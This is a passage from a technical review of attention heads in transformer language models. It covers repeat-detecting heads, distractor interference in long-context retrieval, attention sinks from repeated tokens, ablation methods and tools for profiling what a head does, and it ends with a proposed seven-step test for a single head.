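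The model's attention only partly matches human behaviour. With no fitting noun to distract them, people correctly rejected the verb 75% to 90% of the time, whereas the subject received only 53% to 56% of the model's attention. Nouns that fit in number also drew more attention than nouns that fit in meaning, although the two kinds of fit affected people equally. The model's predictions did reproduce these equal effects. But the experiment doesn't show that attention to "knife" made "cuts" more likely, because predictions can draw on the network's running summary as well as its attention head, and Timkey and Linzen did not alter the attention during the test.

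These matches also differ in kind from those of L0H5 and L1H11. "Cuts" and "knife" are not similar, but a knife can cut. The head compares a verb's requirements with a noun's properties, which is a directed relation. Timkey and Linzen found one head in GPT-2 that attended more to nouns with the right number but not to nouns with the right meaning, and another that showed the reverse. Profiling either head alone would miss one of the two kinds of interference.

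A second line of work compares attention with reading times. In *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025) used a version of attention entropy that runs from 0, when one earlier token gets all the attention, to 1, when all earlier tokens get equal shares. They weighted attention by the length of the value vectors and summed the results across the heads in the last layer. The roughly 725,000 reading times came from 180 people who read ten stories word by word.

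Two models with 252 million parameters were trained on the same news text. One was an ordinary transformer. The other, a Transformer Grammar, also builds the phrase structure of each sentence and replaces every finished phrase with a single vector. The analysis accounted for word length, frequency and how surprising each word was. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy was associated with slower reading of the current word, by 1.8 milliseconds for the ordinary transformer and 2.9 for the Transformer Grammar, compared with an average reading time of 335 milliseconds. Each model's entropy improved the prediction of reading time even when the other's was already included.

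The effects are small but consistent across three training runs of each model. They fit the idea that competing words make retrieval harder, but entropy also rises when attention spreads over words that don't match at all. The outcome measured is people's reading time, so the result provides little evidence about errors in a model's own output.

### Distractors that resemble the target

In tests of long-context retrieval, researchers hide a fact in a long text and vary what surrounds it. Liu measured attention and accuracy in 126,473 trials with five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters (*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, 2026). A typical fact was "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end of the text.

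Length alone did little harm to accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, an Alibaba model, still answered at least 96% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. When Liu filled the same space with statements such as "The secret code of the mountain is 7310", accuracy fell to 11–21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. In tests of up to 2,048 tokens across the five models, the attention that the eight most relevant heads gave to the right statement also fell, from 0.51–0.77 with no filler to 0.17–0.31 with competing statements.

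But statements about the river itself caused most of the drop in accuracy. Liu drew the nouns at random from a list of 51, so some filler gave the river a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without such a conflict and 25% to 52% with at least one. The conflicting statements repeat the noun exactly, and nothing in the text indicates which code is right. Even a head with a perfectly narrow response profile would attend to them as strongly as to the correct statement. Statements about other nouns, which are near matches at most, reduced accuracy little at these lengths. Their separate effect in longer texts is unknown because every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a conflict.

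The same problem affects an experiment by Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They hid a sentence stating a secret numeric code among 50 others, then replaced some of the others with decoys that differed from the true sentence only in the code. They ran 15 trials on Google's Gemma 3 4B for each number of decoys. The last column shows what a model would score by picking one of the stated codes at random.

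| Decoys | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 20 | 7% | 5% |
| 35 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

Ghaffari and colleagues take the steep early fall as evidence that a few confusable sentences are enough to cause failure. But with only 15 trials per row, the results are about what guessing would produce. When the decoys had the same format but a different label, such as "backup code", the model was right every time, even with 100 decoys.

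In another of their experiments, the task had only one right answer. The model had to find a fact about a fictional character, such as Stannis Baratheon's castle, among 300 records totalling about 20,000 tokens.

| Other records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
| Same fictional world, other facts | 100% | 100% |
| Same format, other characters | 89% | 97% |
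| Same format and same surname | 100% | 98% |

More similar names did not cause more errors. The lowest score was 89%, or four errors in 36 valid answers, and only this drop was statistically significant. About a third of the calls to Claude failed, and the models may have known some of the answers from training. The models also had to cite the record that contained the answer. GPT-4.1 always cited the right one, even when its answer was wrong, so its few errors arose after it had found the record. Among records in the same format, Claude cited the right one only 89% of the time. Ghaffari and colleagues did not measure attention in this experiment, so we can't tell whether Claude's errors began with attention to the wrong record.

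### Misleading passages with a single right answer

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) ran a more realistic experiment in *The First Drop of Ink*. They hid a passage containing the answer to a question in up to 128,000 tokens of other text. This text included "hard" distractors, which were Wikipedia passages that a search engine had ranked as relevant but that didn't contain the answer. The rest was either a repeated filler sentence or random Wikipedia passages.

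Accuracy fell most steeply when the first few hard distractor passages appeared. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first tenth of these passages accounted for 58% of the total drop in accuracy. If every passage had lowered accuracy equally, the first tenth would have accounted for 10%.

Gao and colleagues trace this pattern to softmax. Let a token in a hard passage contribute R times as much to the softmax total as a token in an easy one, and let p be the proportion of hard distractors. When distractors make up almost all of the total, attention to the right passage, relative to its level with easy distractors only, is roughly

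1 / (1 + p(R − 1))

The estimate of R comes from the heads in Llama 3.1-8B that gave the right passage the highest scores. On average, hard passages scored 5.83 points higher than easy ones, which makes R about 340. At p = 0.1, attention to the right passage would then be only about 3% of its original level, so further distractors could reduce it by little more. The formula is approximate because it gives every token in a passage the passage's average score.

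Another of their results suggests that attention to hard passages isn't the whole explanation. Lowering the softmax temperature to 0.9 should have favoured the right passage, but it reduced accuracy at every proportion of hard distractors. Gao and colleagues suggest that the change disrupted a model trained at a temperature of 1.

The researchers also shortened the text by removing passages. In one version, they removed random passages and kept about 26,000 tokens of hard passages at every length. In the other, they removed the hard passages. As the text shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved about equally in both versions. If hard passages took nearly all of the competing attention, removing random ones should have helped much less than removing hard ones. Random Wikipedia passages may draw far more attention than the repeated filler, or long texts may impair answers in some other way.

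Other studies have also found that relevant-looking distractors do more damage, but these studies report accuracy rather than attention. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) sorted distractors into five groups by how similar their sentence embeddings were to the question's. As similarity rose, models answered less accurately and wrote longer chains of reasoning. The longer reasoning suggests that the models were checking the distractors, so a model may be able to correct an initial false match even after it has started to write.

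### When the right answer is the near match

Some benchmarks remove the words that a question shares with its answer. If the text mentions a dachshund and the question asks about a dog, a head can't find the passage by matching the word "dog". Liu cites the benchmark NoLiMa, on which accuracy fell faster as the text got longer when there was no such overlap. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) concludes that current models still rely heavily on matching words. It describes training data that replaces a term with its category, so that models have to practise finding answers without shared words.

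In these tests, the passage that the model needs is only a near match, so a narrow response profile would exclude it along with the distractors, and a wide one would admit them all. In tests on NoLiMa, *UNREAL* (2026) found that distractors chosen by a retrieval system lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and that the gap grew as distractors were added. More selective heads therefore aren't enough, and the model has to compare features that separate the answer from other passages on the same subject.

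### Long runs of one token

Exact repeats can cause a different failure. Some models, when told to repeat a word many times, eventually produce unrelated text instead. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the mechanism that creates the attention sink.

In the models studied, the first attention layer gives the first token of a text a distinctive vector. One or two neurons in an early MLP respond to this vector and add very large values at that position, which attracts attention in later layers and makes the token an attention sink. A long run of one token activates the same neurons, so many of the repeated tokens also become attention sinks.

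In the first layer, a "the" late in a long run of repeats gets nearly the same result as a "the" alone at the start of a text, where it can attend only to itself. This happens because attention averages value vectors. Llama and similar models apply position only to queries and keys, so every copy of "the" has the same value vector in the first layer, and the average of a thousand identical vectors is the same as one of them. Only the tokens before the run make a difference. If all scores were equal, 20 such tokens would get half of the attention after 20 repeats but only 2% after 1,000. Yona and colleagues prove that the difference approaches zero as the run grows.

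| Model | Repeats needed to create a sink |
|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 7B | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,200 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4,000 |

Sequences of different tokens that the first layer treats alike can have the same effect.

When the researchers switched off the neurons, the unusually large vectors shrank both at the first token and in the repeated run. They also designed a patch that keeps a sink neuron at its normal level everywhere except at the first token. In their examples, the patched model went on repeating the word as instructed. The patch did little harm to other abilities, as scores on five standard benchmarks changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points across three models.

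The explanation is incomplete. Some words, including "dust" and "bit", did not create sinks in Llama 2 no matter how often they occurred. The details of the first layer's behaviour were also specific to that model. The proof doesn't cover GPT-2, because its position embeddings make the value vectors of two copies of a token differ from the start.

### A signal for hallucination?

Balogh has proposed, but not tested, using false matches to detect hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. He argues that if a repeat-detecting head attends strongly to a token that differs from the current one, the model has registered a memory of something that isn't there. Since the model already computes attention weights, monitoring them would take almost no extra computation.

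The main difficulty is that attention to a similar word is often useful. When "physician" follows "doctor", both words may refer to the same person, and linking them helps the model process the text correctly. An alarm based on L1H11 would go off in these cases because the head responds to synonyms. In Balogh's capacity test, this head also responded to every new token once the text contained 50 different ones. L0H5 rarely gives false alarms, but those it does give are likely to be for other forms of the same word.

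Even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong if hallucinations are rare. Suppose that 1% of the words in a text are made up, and that a head flags half of them along with 4% of the other words, which is the false-alarm rate for L0H1 among 180 different tokens. Only about one in nine of the flagged words would be made up.

A first-layer match with a made-up word also comes too late to explain why the model wrote it. The head compares tokens already in the text, so it can compare the made-up word with earlier ones only after the model has written it. Many made-up statements don't involve a similar word. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle may do so because of an error in its weights, with no other year in the text.

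A fair test would use texts in which people had marked the hallucinated words, and compare the rate of false matches at those words with the rate at correct words that have equally similar neighbours in the text. Liu suggests instead monitoring the amount of attention on the evidence for an answer. This explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss on the correct answer, while length explained 2% to 8%. But in texts without conflicting statements, attention on the evidence explained only 2% to 10%. The method also requires knowing where the evidence is, which is easy in a benchmark but not in ordinary use.

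### Designs that reduce stray attention

The Differential Transformer subtracts one attention pattern from another. As *Differential Mamba* (2025) explains, it splits each head into two, computes a separate softmax for each half, and uses

first weights − λ · second weights

where λ is a learned number. The idea is that both halves give some attention to irrelevant tokens, so subtraction cancels it. The invented numbers below use λ = 0.5.

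| Earlier token | First half | Second half | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Near match | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| All others | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.05 |

The near match loses half of its weight, while the exact repeat loses only a tenth. The near match loses weight only because the second half also attends to it. Otherwise, its weight would stay at 0.20. The resulting weights can also be negative, which an ordinary softmax doesn't allow.

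*Grouped Differential Attention* (2025) assigns more heads to the signal and a smaller, shared set to the noise. *Integral Transformer* (2025) treats attention noise as one of several weaknesses of softmax attention and proposes another way to reduce the noise.

It is unclear why subtraction helps. *NDT* (2026) accepts that the Differential Transformer improves language modelling and the use of long contexts, but disputes the explanation that subtraction cancels noise. It proposes that the two halves help by specialising in different aspects of the text, and it combines them constructively instead of using one to cancel the other. Even if subtraction does cancel noise, that noise includes all irrelevant context, not just false matches. To credit the gains to fewer false matches, researchers would have to measure attention to near matches separately, for instance by running the similarity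 sweep on two models that differ only in whether they use subtraction.

A more direct test is to weaken parts of a trained model's query-key matrices. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* did this in the middle layers of three models that describe images, reducing either the strongest term or the three strongest in each head's matrix. The scores below measure how often the models mention objects that aren't in the image, so lower is better.

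| Model | Original | Strongest terms weakened | Random terms weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4 | 28.6 | 31.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.8 | 33.2 | 34.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 34.1 | 33.8 | 34.0 |

The average reduction is 4%, but most of it comes from the Qwen model. Weakening only the symmetric part of the matrix lowered that model's score to 29.5, while weakening only the antisymmetric part left it at 31.6. The symmetric part captures more than similarity, so this result doesn't identify false matches as the cause. The researchers suggest that the edit weakens learned expectations about which objects appear together. A model might mention a chair because a table is present, even if no head has falsely matched the two.

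## What a response profile shows about a head's job

A narrow response profile shows that a head attends mainly to exact repeats, but not that its job is to give the rest of the model information about which words have appeared before. The conclusion about its job combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence for L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 |
|---|---|---|
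| The head attends to repeats | Attention weights in varied texts | Strong, at least over short distances |
| Its output signals whether a token has appeared before | A way to tell repeated words from new ones using only the output | Apparently none |
| The model relies on that signal | More damage from removing the head where repeats matter than elsewhere | Conflicting |

To test the claim about output, one could train a simple classifier to tell repeated words from new ones using only the head's output, then try it on words and distances that weren't in its training data. For a head in the first layer, success would be strong evidence, because the vectors entering that layer contain nothing about other tokens, so the signal would have to come from the head. For L1H11, success would be weaker evidence, because the first layer may already have written the signal and L1H11 may only pass it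 on.

### Removing the repeat detectors

To test whether the model relies on these heads, Balogh ablated L0H1, L0H5, L1H11 and L3H0 together and measured the change in perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so it rises as predictions get worse. He used 100 sentences that repeat a content word and 100 that don't, and did the same with four induction heads for comparison. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with its average, here over 50 sentences. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals where he reports them.

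| Heads removed | Method | Change with a repeat | Change without a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat detectors | Mean | +9.3% (7.2 to 11.4) | +13.0% (10.2 to 16.1) |
| Repeat detectors | Zero | +14.3% (10.4 to 18.5) | −0.3% (−3.4 to 3.1) |
| Induction heads | Mean | +1.5% (−0.3 to 3.3) | −0.1% |
| Induction heads | Zero | +151.5% | +212.2% |

Zero ablation causes damage only in sentences with repeats, as one would expect of specialised heads, but mean ablation causes slightly more damage in sentences without repeats than in sentences with them.

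The set included L3H0, which Balogh no longer counts as a repeat detector. This probably matters little for the mean-ablation result, because removing L3H0 alone lowered perplexity by only 0.2% with repeats and 0.5% without. Removing L0H1 had the largest effect of any single head, raising perplexity by 3.8% with repeats and 5.6% without. Balogh gives no single-head results for zero ablation, so L3H0 could account for part of the 14.3%.

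### Why the two methods disagree

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given input. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose a head's output is a single number that varies between 5 and 7, with an average of 6. On an input where the output is 7, zero ablation changes it by 7 and mean ablation changes it by 1. Later layers were trained on values around 6, so a zero can disrupt them even if the variation carries no useful information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

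This would explain why setting the induction heads to zero does enormous damage, while setting them to their average does almost none. But it can't explain why, in sentences without repeats, setting the repeat detectors to zero does less damage than setting them to their average.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information that later layers need, while spoofing inserts a value that makes those layers process the input incorrectly, for instance as if it were a different input. Both of Balogh's methods replace the head's output with a value that doesn't depend on the sentence, so they delete the same information, and any difference between their results must come from spoofing.

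A likely source of spoofing is the attention these heads give to the current token, though nobody has tested this explanation. When nothing earlier matches, L0H1 and L0H5 attend almost entirely to the current token, so they mostly write information about it. Mean ablation replaces this information with the same blend of many words at every position, which could give later layers false information about which word they are processing. Zero ablation adds nothing, and the word's own embedding is still in the residual stream.

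Li and Janson's remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They compared it with other methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from the two standard methods in that case is therefore due to spoofing.

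The same reasoning puts an upper limit on what the model loses when the repeat detectors' information disappears, because the best constant can't do more damage than either of the two Balogh tried. The limit is about 9% for sentences with repeats and about zero for those without. But the actual loss could be close to zero for both, so the limits don't show that the heads matter more for repeats.

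Zero and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads most important for mathematical word problems in Llama 3.1-8B. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Mean ablation is also not always more informative. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablating either of two quite different groups of heads lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50.

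### What follows about specialisation

Balogh treats mean ablation as the more principled method and concludes that the heads specialise in repeats but also contribute to other processing. As a control, he mean-ablated ten random selections of other heads from the same layers. For these heads, the change in sentences with repeats minus the change in sentences without them averaged about −0.5 percentage points, with a spread of 1.7. For the repeat detectors, the difference was −3.7, so there is no sign that they have a special role in sentences with repeats. The zero-ablation controls varied too much between selections to be useful.

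The test may also be too weak to detect specialisation. Induction heads depend on repeats, yet mean ablation of four of them had hardly any effect on either kind of sentence. Balogh's sentences contain few repeats that these heads could use. In the sentence about the doctor, for example, different words follow the two occurrences of "doctor", so copying doesn't help. Only "prescribed" and "medicine" come after the repeat, so it can't improve the model's other predictions. The sentences without a repeated content word can still repeat "the", so the detectors can respond in both conditions.

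A better test uses predictions that depend on repeated text. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) gave GPT-2 small a prompt of four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and measured the log-probability of the fourth word. Huang used half of the 200 examples to select the five heads whose removal did the most damage, and the other half to test them. On the test half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. The average drop was 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers.

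The five heads were L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0. Wang and colleagues had listed L0H10 as a duplicate-token head. L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 are not among the five, which is weak evidence against a large role for them in copying, since another head may do the same work when one is ablated. Huang also used only zero ablation, which could have put heads on the list because of spoofing.

Even these controls did not show that the five heads specialise in copying. Removing the heads also made the model worse at simple addition. The extra damage to copying was larger than for most random sets of heads, but chance could explain it (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger run with 500 examples (p = 0.274).

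Huang also found that a small programming mistake can change which heads seem important. The output matrix mixes the results of all twelve heads in a layer. Code that sets part of the layer's output to zero after this mixing removes a mixture of heads instead of the intended head. On the copying task, the faulty version selected five entirely different heads, and its results correlated at only 0.06 with the correct ones.

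The evidence suggests that L0H1, L0H5 and L1H11 specialise in where they attend, but it doesn't yet show that the model uses them for specialised jobs. A fairer ablation test would replace each head's output with the best constant for that head and measure the effect only on words whose prediction depends on a repeat.

### Attention weight and influence

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on the length of its value vector as well as on its attention weight. In Bricken and Pehlevan's example, a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 2. A token with a value vector of length 1 would contribute half that length even with an attention weight of 1.

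They found that this matters in practice. In 500,000 randomly chosen data points each from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, many tokens with very little attention had very long value vectors. Their correction is to make all value vectors the same length, or to account for the differences when interpreting the weights:

contribution of token j = (weight of token j) × |value vector of token j|

The invented numbers below show how much this can change the picture.

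| Earlier token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token (sink) | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| doctor | 0.30 | 4 | 1.2 |
| patient | 0.10 | 20 | 2.0 |

The sink contributes the least despite having the largest weight, and most of the contribution comes from "patient", which has the smallest weight. Bricken and Pehlevan trained two GPT-2 models, only one of which was constrained to have value vectors of equal length. The two performed almost identically, so a model doesn't seem to need the unequal lengths that make attention weights misleading.

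The corrected figure still leaves out direction. Two long contributions can cancel, or a contribution can point in a direction that later layers don't use. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) combines the size of a head's contribution with how far it pushes the output towards a given answer. The study compared the effects of removing the top six heads ranked by this score, by direction alone, and by size alone, using F1, which balances missed and false detections. For cases that the model had correctly detected, removing the heads chosen by the combined score lowered F1 the most (by 0.014, compared with 0.009 and 0.007). For cases that it had correctly rejected, removing those chosen by direction alone lowered F1 the most (by 0.015, compared with 0.009 for each of the others).

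Even the corrected figure overstates the effect of a match for a repeat detector in the first layer, because the earlier word's value vector is nearly the same as the current word's.

Heads can also have similar attention patterns but different outputs. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025), in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, found that nearly all heads in BERT's last layer attended mainly to full stops and commas. But the heads differed when the researchers compared each head's outputs at different positions. One head that attention weights alone would not have set apart produced similar outputs for identical tokens throughout the text and, in one example, for "airport" and "airports".

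Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour. Jain and Wallace found that the weights in text classifiers often did not correlate with other measures of a word's importance. They also argued, as *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) recounts, that very different weights can lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that weights can provide one explanation, even if it is not the only one. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how research then turned to removing heads and measuring the result. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), Dangal and Shakya raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. Attention to these tokens rose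 by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens, but GPT-2 and a small Llama model showed no significant improvement. In OPT-1.3B, losses at longer distances offset small gains at short ones. They conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without causing it. Their change affected all heads at once, so one head's attention to one word could still matter. Attention weights are good evidence of where a head reads from, but an intervention is needed to show that this influences the model's output.

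### Heads with several jobs

A profile measured on one sentence frame can also miss part of what a head does. Frames like Balogh's sentence about the chapter contain no dates, line breaks or long words split into pieces, so they can't show how a head responds to these. HeadVis, the tool Anthropic released in May 2026, shows a head's attention on examples from a broad range of text.

Using it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Luger and colleagues looked at an early head already known for helping to measure the width of a line of text. They found three unrelated behaviours:

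- At a line break, the head attends to a previous line break, which is the behaviour known from earlier work.
- In a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", it attends from "776" to "1".
- In a long word such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

To check whether the three behaviours were distinct, the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most. The behaviours formed separate clusters. Testing the head only on line breaks would have revealed one behaviour accurately but missed the other two.

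Browsing examples suggested that the head responded to all years from 1000 to 1999, and an analysis of individual examples supported this. But when the researchers tried the years one by one in a fixed prompt, they found strong attention only from 1000 to 1986. A controlled sweep like Balogh's can therefore reveal limits that a broad survey misses.

Another head's strongest examples in HeadVis included no multiple-choice questions, although it had seemed to specialise in picking answers to them. The head also helped to classify the sentiment of a text and to follow a dialogue between two speakers, apparently by finding content that the model was about to mention. Luger and colleagues think the head may have a single, more general job, but they don't have a description precise enough to test. Detecting repeats could likewise be one part of a broader job for L1H11.

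A rule can also hold in sentences written to test it but explain only part of a head's behaviour in ordinary text. The head that picked out foreign cities did so reliably in test sentences, but in ordinary text some of its strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places came from the same region.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, examined the weights for heads with multiple jobs. They multiplied the vocabulary's embeddings by each head's value and output matrices to see which tokens the head makes more or less likely when it attends to a given token. They then checked each head for 20 relations in four categories, such as country to capital or English to French. Of the heads that matched at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL matched relations from more than one category, compared with 11% in Llama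 3.1-70B. The method works less well for early layers, where the repeat detectors are, and it covers what a head copies but not how it finds a match.

Balogh's check on Wikipedia passages tested only whether the heads respond to exact repeats, so it doesn't show how many jobs they have. To look for other jobs, one would collect every case in which a head attends strongly to an earlier token and count how many involve neither a repeat nor a near match.

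HeadVis can't reveal rules that depend on competition between tokens, such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", because Luger and colleagues have so far studied only one pair of tokens at a time. The repeat detectors seem to follow such a rule, since they attend to the current token when no earlier token matches.

### How to test one head

Suppose we want to know whether L1H11 attends to "doctor" from "physician" because the two words are similar. A sound test would have seven steps.

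1. Fix the length of the text and the positions of both words, and change only the earlier word. Otherwise, an effect of distance or of competition from extra tokens can look like an effect of similarity. Balogh's sweep kept the earlier word and changed the current one, which also changed the query and the current word's score with itself.

2. Put a few neutral words at the start, and report attention to the first token separately. This prevents surplus attention from counting as a match. Dangal and Shakya met this problem when they measured how attention falls with distance. In a small Llama model, attention at 100 tokens seemed to be 3.7 times as strong as at five tokens, because the token 100 places back was the first one in the text. They left that distance out of their analysis.

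3. Report raw scores beside attention weights, so that stronger competition doesn't pass for a weaker match. The useful figure is the difference between a near match's score and that of an exact repeat in the same position.

4. Count matches at several thresholds, and use the same thresholds for repeats and other words. This prevents the cut-off from creating a result, as Balogh's separate limits for misses and false matches can.

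5. Measure similarity with the head's own queries and keys, so that a difference between the embeddings and the head's comparison doesn't pass for a gradual response. These vectors should come from other sentences. If they came from the test sentence, the curve would merely reproduce the softmax formula. Luger and colleagues took their queries from the phrase "The country X" and their keys from "The city X is well known", and subtracted the averages across countries from both.

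6. Run the head on natural text, and examine moderate attention as well as the strongest examples. This guards against a result that holds only in one sentence frame, and it can reveal other jobs.

7. Replace the key at the earlier position with the key that the head would compute for a different word there, and leave the value vector and everything else unchanged. If attention changes as the measured similarity predicts, the match is causing it. Without this step, the cause could be something else about the text that happens to go with similarity.

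The last step needs many replacement words. In the text about Zambia, Luger and colleagues changed the current word instead of the key. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia removed most of the attention to "a", but the median attention across the 51 other African countries was still 0.27. Testing only Zambia would have exaggerated the effect of a typical replacement.

These steps establish how the head matches words. To test whether the model relies on the match, researchers can let the changed attention affect the output and measure the log-probability of a word whose prediction should depend on the match. Making the same change in other heads from the layer provides a control, and the test words should differ from those used to select the head. If swapping the key of "doctor" for that of an unrelated word removes the attention from "physician" to "doctor" but leaves the log-probability unchanged,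 the match had no measurable effect on the prediction.
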